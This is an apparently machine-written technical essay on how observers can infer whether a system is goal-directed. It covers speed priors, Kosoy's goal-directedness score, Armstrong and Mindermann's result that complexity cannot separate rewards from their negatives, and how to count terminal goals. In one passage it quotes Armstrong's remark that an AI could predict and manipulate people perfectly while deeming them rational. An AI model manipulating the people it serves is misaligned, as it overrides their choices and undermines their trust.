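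When two reference machines disagree, the one with the shorter program for a good explanation tends to dominate the average of their weights. In the example at the start of this section, averaging leaves the device's weight unchanged and gives the goal about half the larger of its two weights, so the result favors an agent by 49 bits. That is reasonable if the first machine is ordinary. But if somebody built the goal into it, the average will keep almost all of that bias, so the observer still has to decide which machines to include.

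## Charging for computation as well as length

If the prior depends only on program length, a short program can copy the planner even if no computer could finish running it. This limits how strongly the evidence can favor an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting devices by a *speed prior* instead, which also penalizes running time, and they expect this to greatly weaken the invariance theorem.

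### What a slow program costs

Schmidhuber proposed the original speed prior in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a close relative, in which a program that takes t steps to produce the record has the weight

2^(−length) / t

The penalty for a program is its length in bits plus log₂ t, where t is the number of steps it runs. Doubling the running time adds one bit, and a million steps add about 20. A 200-bit program that takes a thousand steps per output therefore has a penalty of about 230 bits after a million outputs. Counting running time makes prediction only slightly worse. If a deterministic program generates the outputs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the record's length), the number of prediction errors grows only with the logarithm of that length.

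Both speed priors are computable, unlike the exact universal prior, but they are too slow to compute directly. For Schmidhuber's version, Filan and colleagues give an algorithm that needs roughly 2^(2n) steps for a record of n bits. The 66 moves of the slow route to the blue balloon make a record of 132 bits, so the algorithm would need about 10^79 steps.

Because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, it adds few bits for a copied planner. If the 5,000-bit program for the gridworld's agent mixture needs 10,000 steps per move, it runs for 200 million steps over 20,000 moves, which raises the cap from 5,000 bits to 5,028. The 16,000-bit program that plays Go by exhaustive search has to examine about 250^150 sequences of moves, which is impossible in practice but adds only 1,195 bits.

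The same holds whenever a program can compute the agent mixture in polynomial time. The inequality behind the error bound then limits the evidence for an agent to at most a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the record's length. A hard limit on running time would exclude the Go program, but the observer would have to choose the limit. Filan and colleagues see not having to fix such a limit in advance as an advantage of their prior over an older method of Vovk's.

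### Agents that plan for free

Orseau and colleagues point out that penalizing only devices for their computation time may make everything look like an agent, if a contrived goal can represent any device. The planner computes the value of every action with the Bellman equation, a recursive formula, but an agent explanation receives no penalty for this computation.

Suppose a deterministic device is ℓ bits long and takes s steps per output. After T outputs, its penalty is ℓ + log₂(sT) bits. The contrived goal that copies it has a penalty of ℓ + b bits, plus log₂(T + 1) for the possibility of mistakes. The terms in T nearly cancel, so the contrived goal's penalty is smaller by about log₂ s − b bits. If b is 20, the comparison favors the contrived goal for any device that takes more than about a million steps per output. A program that takes a billion steps per output would be classified as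 an agent by about 10 bits, regardless of what it computes.

To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose giving a goal of l bits the weight 2^(−2l) instead of 2^(−l). One could object that this is ad hoc, since they offer the exponent only as an example and don't argue for 2 over 1.5 or 3. It also penalizes ordinary goals along with contrived ones.

Part of the missing argument comes from Filan and colleagues, who prove that Schmidhuber's prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to giving each program the weight 2^(−2 × length)/t. This prior already doubles the length penalty for devices, so doubling the penalty for goals merely treats the two classes alike. The 2018 paper cites both speed priors without choosing between them, although the choice matters. The table compares a 300-bit device that takes a billion steps per output with its contrived copy, again with b = 20.

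| Weight of a device | Goals at 2^(−l) | Goals at 2^(−2l) |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−length)/t | 10 bits for agent | 310 bits for device |
| 2^(−2 × length)/t (Schmidhuber) | 310 bits for agent | 10 bits for device |

Schmidhuber's prior provides a rationale for the exponent, but the problem returns for devices that take more than 2^40 (about a trillion) steps per output. The correction under the other prior works against nearly all contrived goals, but the objection that its exponent is arbitrary is correct.

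An observer could avoid special exponents by charging agents for planning at the same rate as it charges devices for computation. A contrived goal would then always be charged more than the device it copies, because the planner has to run the device's rule to find out what the goal rewards. But a device that copies a planner takes about as long to run as the planner does, so the two time charges would cancel and the cap for Go would return to about 16,000 bits. To raise the cap, the observer has to charge agents less than devices for computation, and the theory doesn't determine how much less.

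### The effect on ordinary goals

The correction penalizes a goal that takes l bits to describe by l bits more than the ordinary prior does. The agent's margin on the direct route to the magenta balloon is 6.85 nats, or 9.9 bits. If that goal took 10 bits to describe, the correction would reduce the odds from 940 to 1 to roughly even.

The published experiments use neither the speed prior nor the correction. Each of the four goals has a weight of 1/4, equivalent to two bits, so if the penalty were doubled, the agent would lose two bits, or nothing if the observer then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. A 200-bit goal would lose 200 bits, and the triangle would need about 800 more moves to make up for it at the slow route's rate of a quarter of a bit per move.

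The correction also makes verdicts more sensitive to the reference machine. If switching machines lengthens a goal by c bits, its log weight now falls by 2c. The devices' log weights can still change by c because of length, so the safe margin rises from 2c to 3c, before counting any change in running times. Filan and colleagues assume that one universal machine can simulate another with a polynomial slowdown. If the slowdown is quadratic, a computation of a billion steps becomes one of 10^18 steps, and its penalty rises from 30 bits to 60. The observer has to add an allowance for this that grows with the logarithm of the running time, so the safe margin now depends on the length of the record.

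### Scoring behaviour by how hard it is to match

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy does without a competing class of devices. Her measure applies to a *policy*, a complete rule for what a system does after every possible history. The policy scores high if a simple goal accounts for behaviour that no simple policy could match. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, defines the score as

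g(π) = max over U and M of [ K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π) − K(U, M) ]

Here U is a utility function, and M is a universal machine whose length-based prior supplies the agent's beliefs. "At least as well" means with at least as high an expected utility under U and those beliefs. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest description of both. In her earlier version, called *goal-directed intelligence*, the complexity of the beliefs is their divergence from a universal prior.

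Suppose a goal and a set of beliefs together take 300 bits to specify, and the shortest program that does as well as the observed policy takes 1,000 bits. The policy then scores at least 700. If a 350-bit program did just as well, this goal would support a score of only 50, however complicated the observed policy was.

A contrived goal scores about zero or less because it contains the policy's whole rule. It therefore takes at least about as many bits as the policy, while the simplest policy that does well enough takes no more bits than the policy itself. In an exchange about the earlier version, a reader objected that a short wrapper turns any policy into a reward function and back, so a policy could never be much more complex than its goal. Kosoy agreed that this holds for the contrived goal but replied that the score uses the best goal available, and that the policy can be far more complex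 than other goals. The reader's construction shows only that every policy has a goal with a score near zero.

A policy shouldn't score highly just because it is complex, either. A policy that follows a list of a million coin tosses takes about a million bits to describe, but most such policies serve no simple goal unusually well. Kosoy conjectures that a policy generated at random has an average score no higher than about the length of the program that generates it.

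Copied planners would be a problem for this measure too if the environment were computable, because they would cap the score at about the planner's length. Kosoy at first concluded that the measure had to count computation. She then noticed that a universal prior avoids the problem, because no program can compute that prior or plan optimally under it. AIXI's score is therefore infinite. A computable policy scores at most about its own length, and Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency.

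The unbounded version still undervalues short programs that compute for a long time. A reader of the 2023 article considered a program that approximates optimal planning and has a parameter that sets its thoroughness. The parameter can be a huge number with a short description, such as a value of the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits. By the reader's heuristic argument, the program's score is at most about 2C + log₂ k, where C is the length of the planning algorithm and k is the number given to the function. With C = 5,000 and k = 1,000,000, that is about 10,020 bits for a planner more thorough than any physical computer could run. Kosoy replied that this is why she considers the unbounded version a toy model, and that a realistic version would have to count computation.

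### Five prices

The bounded version also counts computation. It represents a policy as a circuit built by a program. The circuit takes the system's internal state and latest input and returns the next state and output. The policy's complexity is a weighted sum of five quantities.

| Resource | What it measures | How it enters the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | Length of the program | Directly, at a price of 1 |
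| Computation time | Size of the circuit | As a logarithm, times a price |
| Computation space | Depth of the circuit or log of the number of states, whichever is larger | Directly, times a price |
| Precomputation time | Running time of the program | As a logarithm, times a price |
| Precomputation space | Memory the program needs | Directly, times a price |

For a trained system, precomputation corresponds to training and computation to applying the result. Kosoy takes the logarithm of the times so that a brute-force search through all strings of n bits counts about as much as storing n bits.

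The definition leaves four of the penalties unspecified. Suppose that a goal and a prior together take 300 bits to describe, and that only two policies do well enough. One is a 10,000-bit table that needs almost no computation, and the other is a 400-bit program that constructs its circuit by a search of 2^100 steps. If precomputation time is the only resource penalized besides length, the score for this goal is as follows.

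| Price of precomputation time | Cost of table | Cost of search | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 400 | 100 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 200 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,400 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,400 | 9,700 |

The behaviour is the same in every row, so the computation penalties are an additional choice, and here they matter more than most changes of reference machine would. Kosoy thinks that raising the penalties can lower a score by at most a constant. If so, a policy that scores high under low penalties also scores high under higher ones. This would help only if observers could agree on the lowest reasonable penalties.

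She also suggests turning the choice into a measurement. With a single resource, one could look for the lowest penalty per unit at which a policy's score becomes infinite, making the policy *perfectly* goal-directed. This works only for policies that reach an infinite score at some penalty. Another option is to derive the penalties from the observer's situation. Orseau and colleagues mention a prior that depends on the observer's computational limits and background knowledge, and an observer with a laptop has reason to penalize a long search more than an observer with a data center does. The two might then disagree about the same system, though each could explain why.

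### What happens on another machine

Kosoy states that changing the reference machine changes a score by O(1), meaning at most a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. This follows from the invariance theorem. If c is the translation constant, the length of the simplest adequate policy changes by at most c bits, and so does the joint length of the goal and the beliefs. The score therefore changes by at most 2c bits. The same bound applies to the log odds between agent and device with unrescaled weights.

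Kosoy's measure improves on the Bayesian comparison by counting the beliefs toward the total description length. In the Bayesian comparison, a dogmatic machine, which makes AIXI follow some policy because it expects punishment otherwise, could move the log odds without limit as the record grew. In Kosoy's measure, such a machine scores about zero, as a contrived goal does. It has to contain the policy it enforces, so describing it takes about as many bits as describing the policy. Hutter and Legg's intelligence measure does not count the bits needed to describe the beliefs.

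The constant for translating between machines can still determine whether a modest score is positive. If translation takes 232 bits in each direction, a policy that scores 300 on one machine could score 764 or zero on another. A score above 464 on one machine is sure to be positive on the other.

Kosoy's further claim, that perfect goal-directedness does not depend on the machine, is also correct, since infinity minus 2c is still infinity. But no program an observer could run is perfectly goal-directed. In the unbounded version, a computable policy's score is at most about its length, so only incomputable policies are perfect. In the bounded version, perfection means that no system with finitely many internal states can do as well, which rules out every computer with limited memory.

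### What a finite record can establish

The measure takes a whole policy, including what the system would do after histories that never occur. An observer has only a record of what the system did, and many policies fit that record. For example, one policy that fits the 66 moves of the slow route to the blue balloon lists those moves and then always goes up. It can be written in about 132 bits plus a constant, so its score is no higher than that. Another policy makes the same 66 moves and then starts to plan like a very good approximation of AIXI, and its score could be enormous.

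With four possible moves, a record therefore cannot guarantee a score of more than about two bits per move plus a constant. To guarantee 464 bits, the observer would need roughly 230 moves, even if every move were as informative as possible and the constant were negligible. She would also have to show that no shorter program does as well, and no general method can show this. To go beyond what the record guarantees, she has to assume something about how the system would continue. A Bayesian prior over policies would supply such an assumption, but it would bring back the dependence on a prior that the score was supposed to reduce.

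### Whether a high score pins down a goal

Even when the whole policy is known, more than one goal may score well. Kosoy conjectured that intelligent agents have well-defined goals and priors. Roughly, this means that if two pairs of goal and prior both give a policy a high enough score, then behaviour that is optimal for one pair is nearly optimal for the other. She later wrote that she thought her formal statement was false, although another version might work.

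*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* returns to the question in a simpler setting, with the agent's beliefs fixed in advance. Scores still change by only a constant when the observer measures lengths on a different machine, but they can change by more when she changes the machine that supplies the beliefs. Kosoy conjectured that if AIXI would follow the same policy for two computable utility functions, then near any given history one function is a rescaled version of the other, with a constant added. The article now marks this as false too. One can set any utility function to zero after some action that the optimal policy never takes. The policy remains optimal, but the two functions are completely different after that action.

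A reader found another counterexample that does not depend on untaken actions. It uses two utility functions, each with a different formula based on how long a history repeats one action and one observation from the start. Under plausible assumptions about the prior, always choosing that action is optimal for both functions, yet neither is a rescaling of the other. This policy is so simple that its score is about zero, so the example doesn't refute a conjecture restricted to high scores. The reader suspects that the problem persists at high scores but found it hard to construct an example with an incomputable policy. Kosoy has left open whether some repaired version of the conjecture is true.

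## Which goal the winning explanation attributes

Suppose the agent mixture has won by a wide margin, and the observer looks up the goal with the highest posterior probability. If two goals are paired with the same planner, changing the reference machine moves the odds between them by at most 2c bits, the same bound as for agent and device. But the behaviour expected under a goal also depends on the planner, so with a different planner the same behaviour can be evidence for a different goal.

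### A policy as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows neither a person's goal nor their planner. They write the person's policy π as the result of applying a planner p to a reward function R:

p(R) = π

The planner can be any function from rewards to policies, so it can represent any bias or weakness of reasoning. A planner p and a reward R form a *compatible* pair (p, R) for a policy if p maps R to that policy. The observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching the person for longer would add no information.

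Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. Without assumptions about the planner, then, behaviour doesn't rule out any goal. This is a problem for anyone who wants to help the person, because whatever the helper does, the person might have a reward function under which the helper's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

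Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this result still holds when simpler hypotheses get more weight, which is usually enough to eliminate results of this kind.

### Three degenerate pairs

Take the triangle that goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns right. Three strange pairs produce exactly this policy.

| Planner | Reward | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the observed policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and follows the rule anyway |
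| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the rule gives, 0 for any other | It wants to follow the rule |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the rule gives, 0 for any other | It hates following the rule and always does what it hates most |

No degenerate planner-reward pair needs to be much longer than the shortest compatible pair. Suppose the shortest program for some policy takes 1,000 bits. Any compatible pair becomes a program for the policy when combined with a short instruction to run the planner on the reward. If that instruction takes 20 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 980 bits. A degenerate pair needs only the policy and a short wrapper, such as "ignore the reward" or "give 1 if the action matches". With a 20-bit wrapper, it takes at most 1,020 bits, within 40 bits of the minimum.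 Neither the instruction nor the wrapper grows with the policy, so the bound would still be 40 bits for a policy of a billion bits.

### The opposite goal

Let −p be the planner that negates every reward and then plans as p does. Applying −p to −R gives the same policy as applying p to R, because the two negations cancel. So the woman who takes the bus to see her mother might want never to see her and always choose the plan that serves this wish worst.

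The reversed pair is the original pair plus two negations. If these take six bits, the prior favors the original by 64 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity fails to distinguish a reasonable reward function from its negative, which is slightly too strong, since 64 to 1 is a real preference. But the two pairs predict the same action in every situation, so no observed decision can change these odds. The six-bit margin is guaranteed to survive a change of reference machine only if the translation constant is below three bits. On a machine whose basic search instruction looks for the lowest value instead of the highest, the reversed pair could be the shorter one.

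Opposite goals can also explain the same action without any perverse planning. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a full house at poker and loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this case a diagnostic decision exists, because the two Alices would act differently if they knew Bob's cards. An observer could also look at how Alice reaches her decision, if they know what the variables in her head stand for.

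In MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, multiplying a utility function by any nonzero number, even a negative one, leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is therefore as goal-directed with respect to cheese as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention an easy fix, which is to give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance.

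### The choice of language, and computation time

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their theorem is false in some languages. A language could encode the pair people would consider reasonable as the string "0" and give every other pair an extremely long encoding. They regard deciding which languages are reasonable as a long-standing open problem. They call a language *c-reasonable* if building any of the three degenerate pairs from a compatible pair, or negating both of its parts, adds at most c bits. In such a language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

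This definition is easy to satisfy, even if one could object that it assumes most of what it is supposed to prove. In most programming languages, finding the action with the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison. As with Petersen's machine, the counterexample works only because other programs can't use the stored pair. If they could, "that pair, with both parts negated" would be a short program too, and so would each degenerate pair.

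An appendix to the paper discusses whether counting computation time would help. The greedy planner must check the reward of every action, so it runs the policy once per action. With four actions, it takes four times as long, which adds only two bits under a logarithmic penalty. A penalty that counts every step directly would be larger, but the planner can avoid it by reading the reward function's source code, detecting that it only rewards agreement with a policy, and running that policy once. The indifferent planner takes about as long as the policy itself, so it needs no such workaround.

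Penalizing only complicated goals, or only complicated planners, fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

### Could the reasonable pair be the shortest?

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum, but Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable pair is further away. A reasonable pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues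 with them. Picking one pair therefore seems to require information that the policy doesn't contain. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues more briefly that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy.

It does not follow that the reasonable pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because a complicated pair can still be the shortest way to produce a complicated policy. If the brain works by applying something like a planner to something like a set of goals, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may do the same. The degenerate pairs would then contain the reasonable pair plus a wrapper, and a 20-bit wrapper would make each of them about a million times less probable. But it would be a lucky coincidence if the shortest program split into the same two parts that people have in mind when they call each other irrational.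 Even then, the reversed pair would be only a few bits longer.

### What a fixed planner rules out

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational or as a plausible goal, and that observation alone cannot supply them. Orseau and colleagues make such an assumption when they fix the planner. They choose the ε-greedy rule "for simplicity" and because it is popular in reinforcement learning, but the rule also determines how behaviour is divided into goal and error, since it treats any action that isn't a best action for the goal as a random slip.

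This assumption rules out the indifferent planner. In the gridworld, the list of four goals also rules out the other two degenerate pairs. If the list includes every computable goal, however, the greedy pair returns as a contrived goal, built by the same construction that limited the evidence for a device.

The anti-greedy pair also reappears. If a goal gives 0 for the action the rule prescribes and 1 for any other, three of the four actions tie for best. Following the rule is then the only mistake the agent can make, and an agent with an error rate of 1 makes it every time. If the triangle follows the rule for T steps, the formula gives this record a probability of 1/(T + 1), the same as under the goal of following the rule. The method therefore can't distinguish between these two goals from the record.

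With only two actions, even an ordinary goal can be indistinguishable from its opposite. Suppose a lamp's choices affect only the current step. "Keep the room lit" with an error rate of 10% then makes the same predictions as "keep the room dark" with an error rate of 90%. Since the prior gives all error rates equal weight, the two goals assign the same probability to every possible record. Even a record of the lamp staying on for a thousand steps doesn't favor "keep the room lit", because "keep the room dark" with a high error rate explains it equally well.

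Having four actions to choose from usually breaks the tie. If each goal has one best action at every step, and ten moves are all best for one goal and all mistakes for another, the first goal makes those moves 3^10, or about 59,000, times more probable, because the planner spreads its mistakes over three directions. To break the tie for the lamp, the observer has to restrict the error rate. If it can't exceed 1/2, ten steps with the light on favor "keep the room lit" by 2,047 to 1. This restriction assumes that systems achieve their goals more often than not, which is sensible, but no record of the lamp could support it.

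In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong connects the problem with Dennett's intentional stance. People take this stance to predict behavior, but all compatible pairs predict equally well, so good predictions are no evidence that the attributed preferences are the right ones. Armstrong writes that an AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong." The usual attributions feel natural because people model each other with the same evolved capacity for empathy.

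### Goals that any behaviour satisfies

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so all four actions tie. Under the formula of Orseau and colleagues, the planner then assigns each action a probability of 1/4, for a log loss of 2 bits per step. A constant reward therefore predicts behaviour no better than uniform guessing, and it would not beat every other goal if the observer included it in the list.

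On the slow route to the blue balloon, the constant reward's loss is 132 bits for 66 moves, while the blue goal's loss is about 102 bits, even with all the mistakes. With equal prior weights, the odds favor the blue goal by about a billion to one.

Read literally, the published formula penalizes the constant reward even more. It averages over error rates, which adds log₂(T + 1) bits even though no action can be a mistake. The earlier calculation for the randomly moving triangle, which classified it as an "agent" once the observer added an indifferent goal to the list, left out this penalty. With the penalty included, the triangle is again classified as a "device", at odds of roughly 9 to 1.

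Trivial goals have one advantage in that they are short to describe. Suppose the blue goal takes 100 bits more to describe than a constant reward. The slow route provides a little under half a bit of evidence per move, so the triangle would need about 220 moves, more than three such trips, before the blue goal became as probable as the constant reward. A flawless agent with one best action at every step would need 53 moves. On a short record, an observer with a length-based prior may therefore find a trivial goal most probable.

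The balloon goals are rewards that are constant except in one place, and they predict well only because of discounting. Without it, any route that eventually reached the balloon would be equally good. The opposite goal, a reward everywhere except at the magenta balloon, predicts very little because almost every move avoids the balloon. With this planner, it would explain a direct route to the balloon far worse than "reach the magenta balloon" would.

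An easy goal can also explain the behaviour it produces less well than a narrower goal does. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for a small gridworld in which the goal region covered one square or several. As the region grew, the actual goal explained the policy less well. The best-fitting goal kept a high score, because the policy always led to the nearest goal squares, and a goal consisting of only those squares predicted it better. An observer who picked the best-fitting goal would attribute a narrower goal than the one that had produced the behaviour.

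### Mistakes that follow a pattern

An average chess player wants to win but keeps missing the same kinds of threats and falling for the same kinds of traps. Suppose that out of 35 legal moves, a player chooses the best one 30% of the time, one of five tempting alternatives 65% of the time, and any other move 5% of the time. The ε-greedy planner gives each tempting move a probability of about 2%, less than blind guessing would. With winning as its goal, this planner still predicts the player's moves better than blind guessing, but by only 0.7 bits per move, compared with 2.2 for a planner that accounts for which moves are tempting.

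Systematic mistakes slow the inference down and can also lead it to a different goal. If a player captures every piece they can, even when doing so is a mistake, the goal "capture pieces" may predict the moves better than "win the game".

Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, measured the effect of such habits. In their motivating example, a person always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, although going east first would take just as long. When this person sets off east, an observer who assumes only efficient planning considers the store and the workplace equally likely destinations. An observer who knows the habit considers the workplace more likely. In a 9 × 9 maze with agents that had preferred routes, a method that assumed reward-maximising behaviour scored only 0.3 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods that had learned a separate policy for each goal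 from demonstrations scored nearly perfectly. These methods required each demonstration to be labelled with its goal, so they replace an assumption about the planner with prior knowledge of the goals. For agents built on language models, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* considers the standard assumptions about near-optimal behaviour unlikely to hold.

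Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mistakes about the planner are harmless for an observer with unlimited data. If she assumes perfect optimality, no deviation from it is harmless. If she assumes a *Boltzmann* planner, whose probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the action's value, she will infer a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the best actions are always the most likely ones. The chess player above meets this condition, since the best move has a probability of 30% and each tempting one only 13%. The walker doesn't, because the two routes are equally good but the park route is much more likely, so the observer would infer that the walker values it more.

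The standard planner models also do not tolerate a wrong model of the environment or, generally, a wrong discount factor. For the balloon goals, though, any discount factor between 0 and 1 makes the same shortest routes best.

Wrong beliefs can be impossible to detect from actions alone. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of them. If half of all failures feel like successes, options that succeed 20% and 60% of the time feel as if they succeed 60% and 80% of the time. The person's choices then have the same distribution as those of an unbiased person whose options really are that good. An observer can test for confirmation bias, where confidence makes people discount bad news, by forcing a series of failures and seeing whether the person gives up on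 the option. This works because biased and unbiased people are predicted to choose differently after the failures. No such experiment could expose a reversed pair.

Economists have the same difficulty. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices don't determine both what people want and what they believe, so researchers have to fix one to infer the other. For professional tennis players, researchers could reasonably assume a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, then estimate what servers believed about their serves. Fixing the beliefs instead still leaves many possible rewards, because adding a bonus for entering any state and subtracting it on leaving, with an adjustment for discounting, doesn't change which actions are best.

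## How many terminal goals the comparison finds

Once an observer has fixed the planner and the environment model, she can compare single goals by their lengths and their predictions. She may also want to know how many terminal goals the system has. The woman who stops at the cash machine every Friday may value only the visits to her mother, or she may also value having cash. To decide between these, the observer needs a rule for counting goals, which a utility function doesn't provide.

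### Why a count needs a language

A utility function returns a single number, however many things the agent cares about. Suppose a system collects coins and keys in a maze and values both for their own sake, with a coin worth twice as much as a key. Its utility function is

2 × coins + keys

and the planner works only with this total. An observer can combine any two terminal goals into one in this way. Even a strict ranking, in which keys matter only as a tie-breaker, just requires a very small weight on keys.

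She can also split one goal into two. If the maze contains gold and silver coins, "coins" is the same function as "gold coins + silver coins". The system now has two terminal goals instead of one but behaves exactly as before.

The observer can get a definite number by choosing a language in which goals are separate items and counting the items in the shortest description, but the number then depends on the vocabulary. For example, a language might have a word for "loot", which covers coins and keys, but no word for "coin". In this language, a system that values coins and keys equally has the single goal "loot", and a system that values only coins has the goal "loot except keys". If "except" takes 2 bits and every other word takes 10, the first description is 10 bits long and the second is 22. In a language with the words "coin" and "key", the lengths are reversed.

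If we try to do without words and ask whether the system prefers an extra key when everything else stays the same, the answer depends on what "everything else" includes. A system that values keys and coins equally prefers the extra key if the number of coins is fixed. If the total amount of loot is fixed, it is indifferent, because an extra key means one coin fewer.

Combining goals also limits what an observer can learn from data. Suppose she compares all one-goal explanations with all two-goal explanations, and her list of single goals includes every computable utility function. The list then contains the sum of every pair of goals. Each sum makes the same predictions as its pair and is at most b bits longer, where b is the length of the instruction "add these". The evidence for two goals over one can therefore never exceed b bits, for the same reason that a copied planner caps the evidence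 for an agent. To learn anything about the number of goals from the record, the observer has to shorten the list, for example by allowing only goals that name one kind of object.

### Coins and keys

Suppose she does this, in a language where naming a kind of object as a goal takes 10 bits and joining two goals takes 2. "Coins" then takes 10 bits and "coins and keys" takes 22. The two-goal explanation is 12 bits longer, so the prior odds against it are 4,096 to 1.

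Keys open chests, and chests contain coins, so an agent that wants only coins will also collect keys as an instrumental goal. Both explanations share an environment model in which keys open chests. As long as every key opens a chest, both explanations predict the same moves, and the odds are still 4,096 to 1 after a thousand keys.

A decision can distinguish one goal from two only if it involves a key the system doesn't need for opening chests. Suppose all the chests are open, the system knows this, and one more key lies a short detour away. If the planner picks the worse option 5% of the time, the system takes the key with probability 0.95 if it values keys for their own sake and 0.05 if it doesn't. The ratio is 19, so each useless key the system takes adds log₂ 19, or 4.25 bits, in favor of two goals. Three such keys give 12.7 bits, just enough to favor two goals, at odds of 1.7 to 1. After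 five, the odds are about 600 to 1. Each useless key the system leaves behind subtracts 4.25 bits.

| Assumption | Extra length of "coins and keys" | Evidence per useless key taken | Useless keys needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 12 bits | 4.25 bits | 3 |
| "Key" takes 2 bits | 4 bits | 4.25 bits | 1 |
| "Key" takes 40 bits | 42 bits | 4.25 bits | 10 |
| Error rate of 20% | 12 bits | 2 bits | 7 |
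| Useless keys cost nothing to take | 12 bits | 0.93 bits | 13 |

The second and third rows differ only in the language. A system that has taken five useless keys has two terminal goals if the language has a short word for "key", and one if describing a key takes 40 bits.

This disagreement ends if the system keeps taking useless keys, because the comparison is between two single explanations with different predictions, and the evidence separating them can grow without limit. With interpreters of 232 bits in each direction, for which the safe margin is 464 bits, about 110 more useless keys would decide the comparison on both machines. Finding that many is difficult in a maze where nearly every key opens something, because diagnostic decisions are rare there however long the record is.

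The last row covers keys that lie on the system's route. An agent that wants only coins is indifferent to such a key, so the planner takes it half the time, and the ratio is only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. However, these keys can reveal even a slight interest in keys. If a key is worth a hundredth of a coin to the system, it will pick up one on its route but leave one that costs a tenth of a coin, just as it would if it didn't value keys. "Values keys" is therefore a family of explanations with different weights. Specifying one of 16 possible weights takes 4 more bits, and the observer needs a fourth useless key to offset them.

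The calculations so far assume that the observer knows the error rate. Orseau and colleagues instead average over all error rates. If each decision has two options, and the system has made N ordinary decisions correctly and then taken m useless keys, their formula gives a Bayes factor of C(N + m, m) in favor of two goals. C(N + m, m) is the number of ways to choose m items out of N + m.

With no ordinary decisions this equals 1, so useless keys alone provide no evidence, because an agent that wants only coins and nearly always errs would take them too. After 20 correct ordinary decisions, three useless keys give 10.8 bits, which is not enough, and four give 13.4, which is. After 100, two keys are enough. Ordinary decisions, in which keys do open chests, favor neither explanation directly, but they show that the system rarely errs, which makes a useless key harder to explain as a mistake.

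The comparison also depends on whether the system knows the chests are open. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of one more chest with ten coins in it, the key is worth one coin on average, and an agent that wants only coins will make a detour for the key that costs half a coin. An observer who overlooked this belief would infer a second terminal goal. Similarly, the woman might still stop at the cash machine after the bus starts taking cards because she doesn't trust the card reader.

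### Goals held in turn

A system with two terminal goals may pursue both at once, for example by maximizing the sum of coins and keys, or pursue one for a while and then the other. Some decisions help distinguish these hypotheses. Suppose the left corridor leads to three coins, the right to three useless keys, and the middle to two of each. An agent that values coins and keys equally takes the middle corridor, one that currently wants only coins goes left, and one that currently wants only keys goes right. Assume the agent errs 5% of the time, split equally between the two worse options. Choosing the middle corridor is then 38 times more probable if the system pursues both goals at once than if it pursues one at a time, which is 5.2 bits of evidence.

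The 2018 gridworld has one path of this kind, on which the triangle turns away from its first balloon and goes to the green one. Letting agents switch goals changes a 40-bit lead for the device into a 49-bit lead for the agent, with the same planner, map and four goals.

Under the *switching prior*, the observer updates the weights of the four goals by Bayes' rule after each step t. She then keeps a fraction t/(t + 1) of each weight and divides the remaining 1/(t + 1) equally among the goals. No goal's weight can therefore fall below 1/[4(t + 1)], which is 1/84 after 20 steps. Without this floor, the weight of a goal that the triangle has been ignoring quickly becomes very small. At an error rate of 5%, ten moves that are right for one balloon and wrong for the green one leave the green balloon 58 bits behind. The observer would then need to see about ten moves toward it to return to even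 odds.

The result equals an average over every possible sequence of goals. Orseau and colleagues found that this average did not combine well with their exact formula for unknown error rates, so they averaged over 50 fixed rates instead. An agent that never changes its goal loses at most ln(t + 1) nats, or 4.2 nats after 66 steps.

Their account of the path is slightly inconsistent. They write that the triangle goes toward the magenta balloon first, but they also report that from step 3 to step 19 it seems to be heading for any balloon except the magenta one, and they then describe it as leaving the blue one. The first target was probably blue, though this doesn't affect the numbers.

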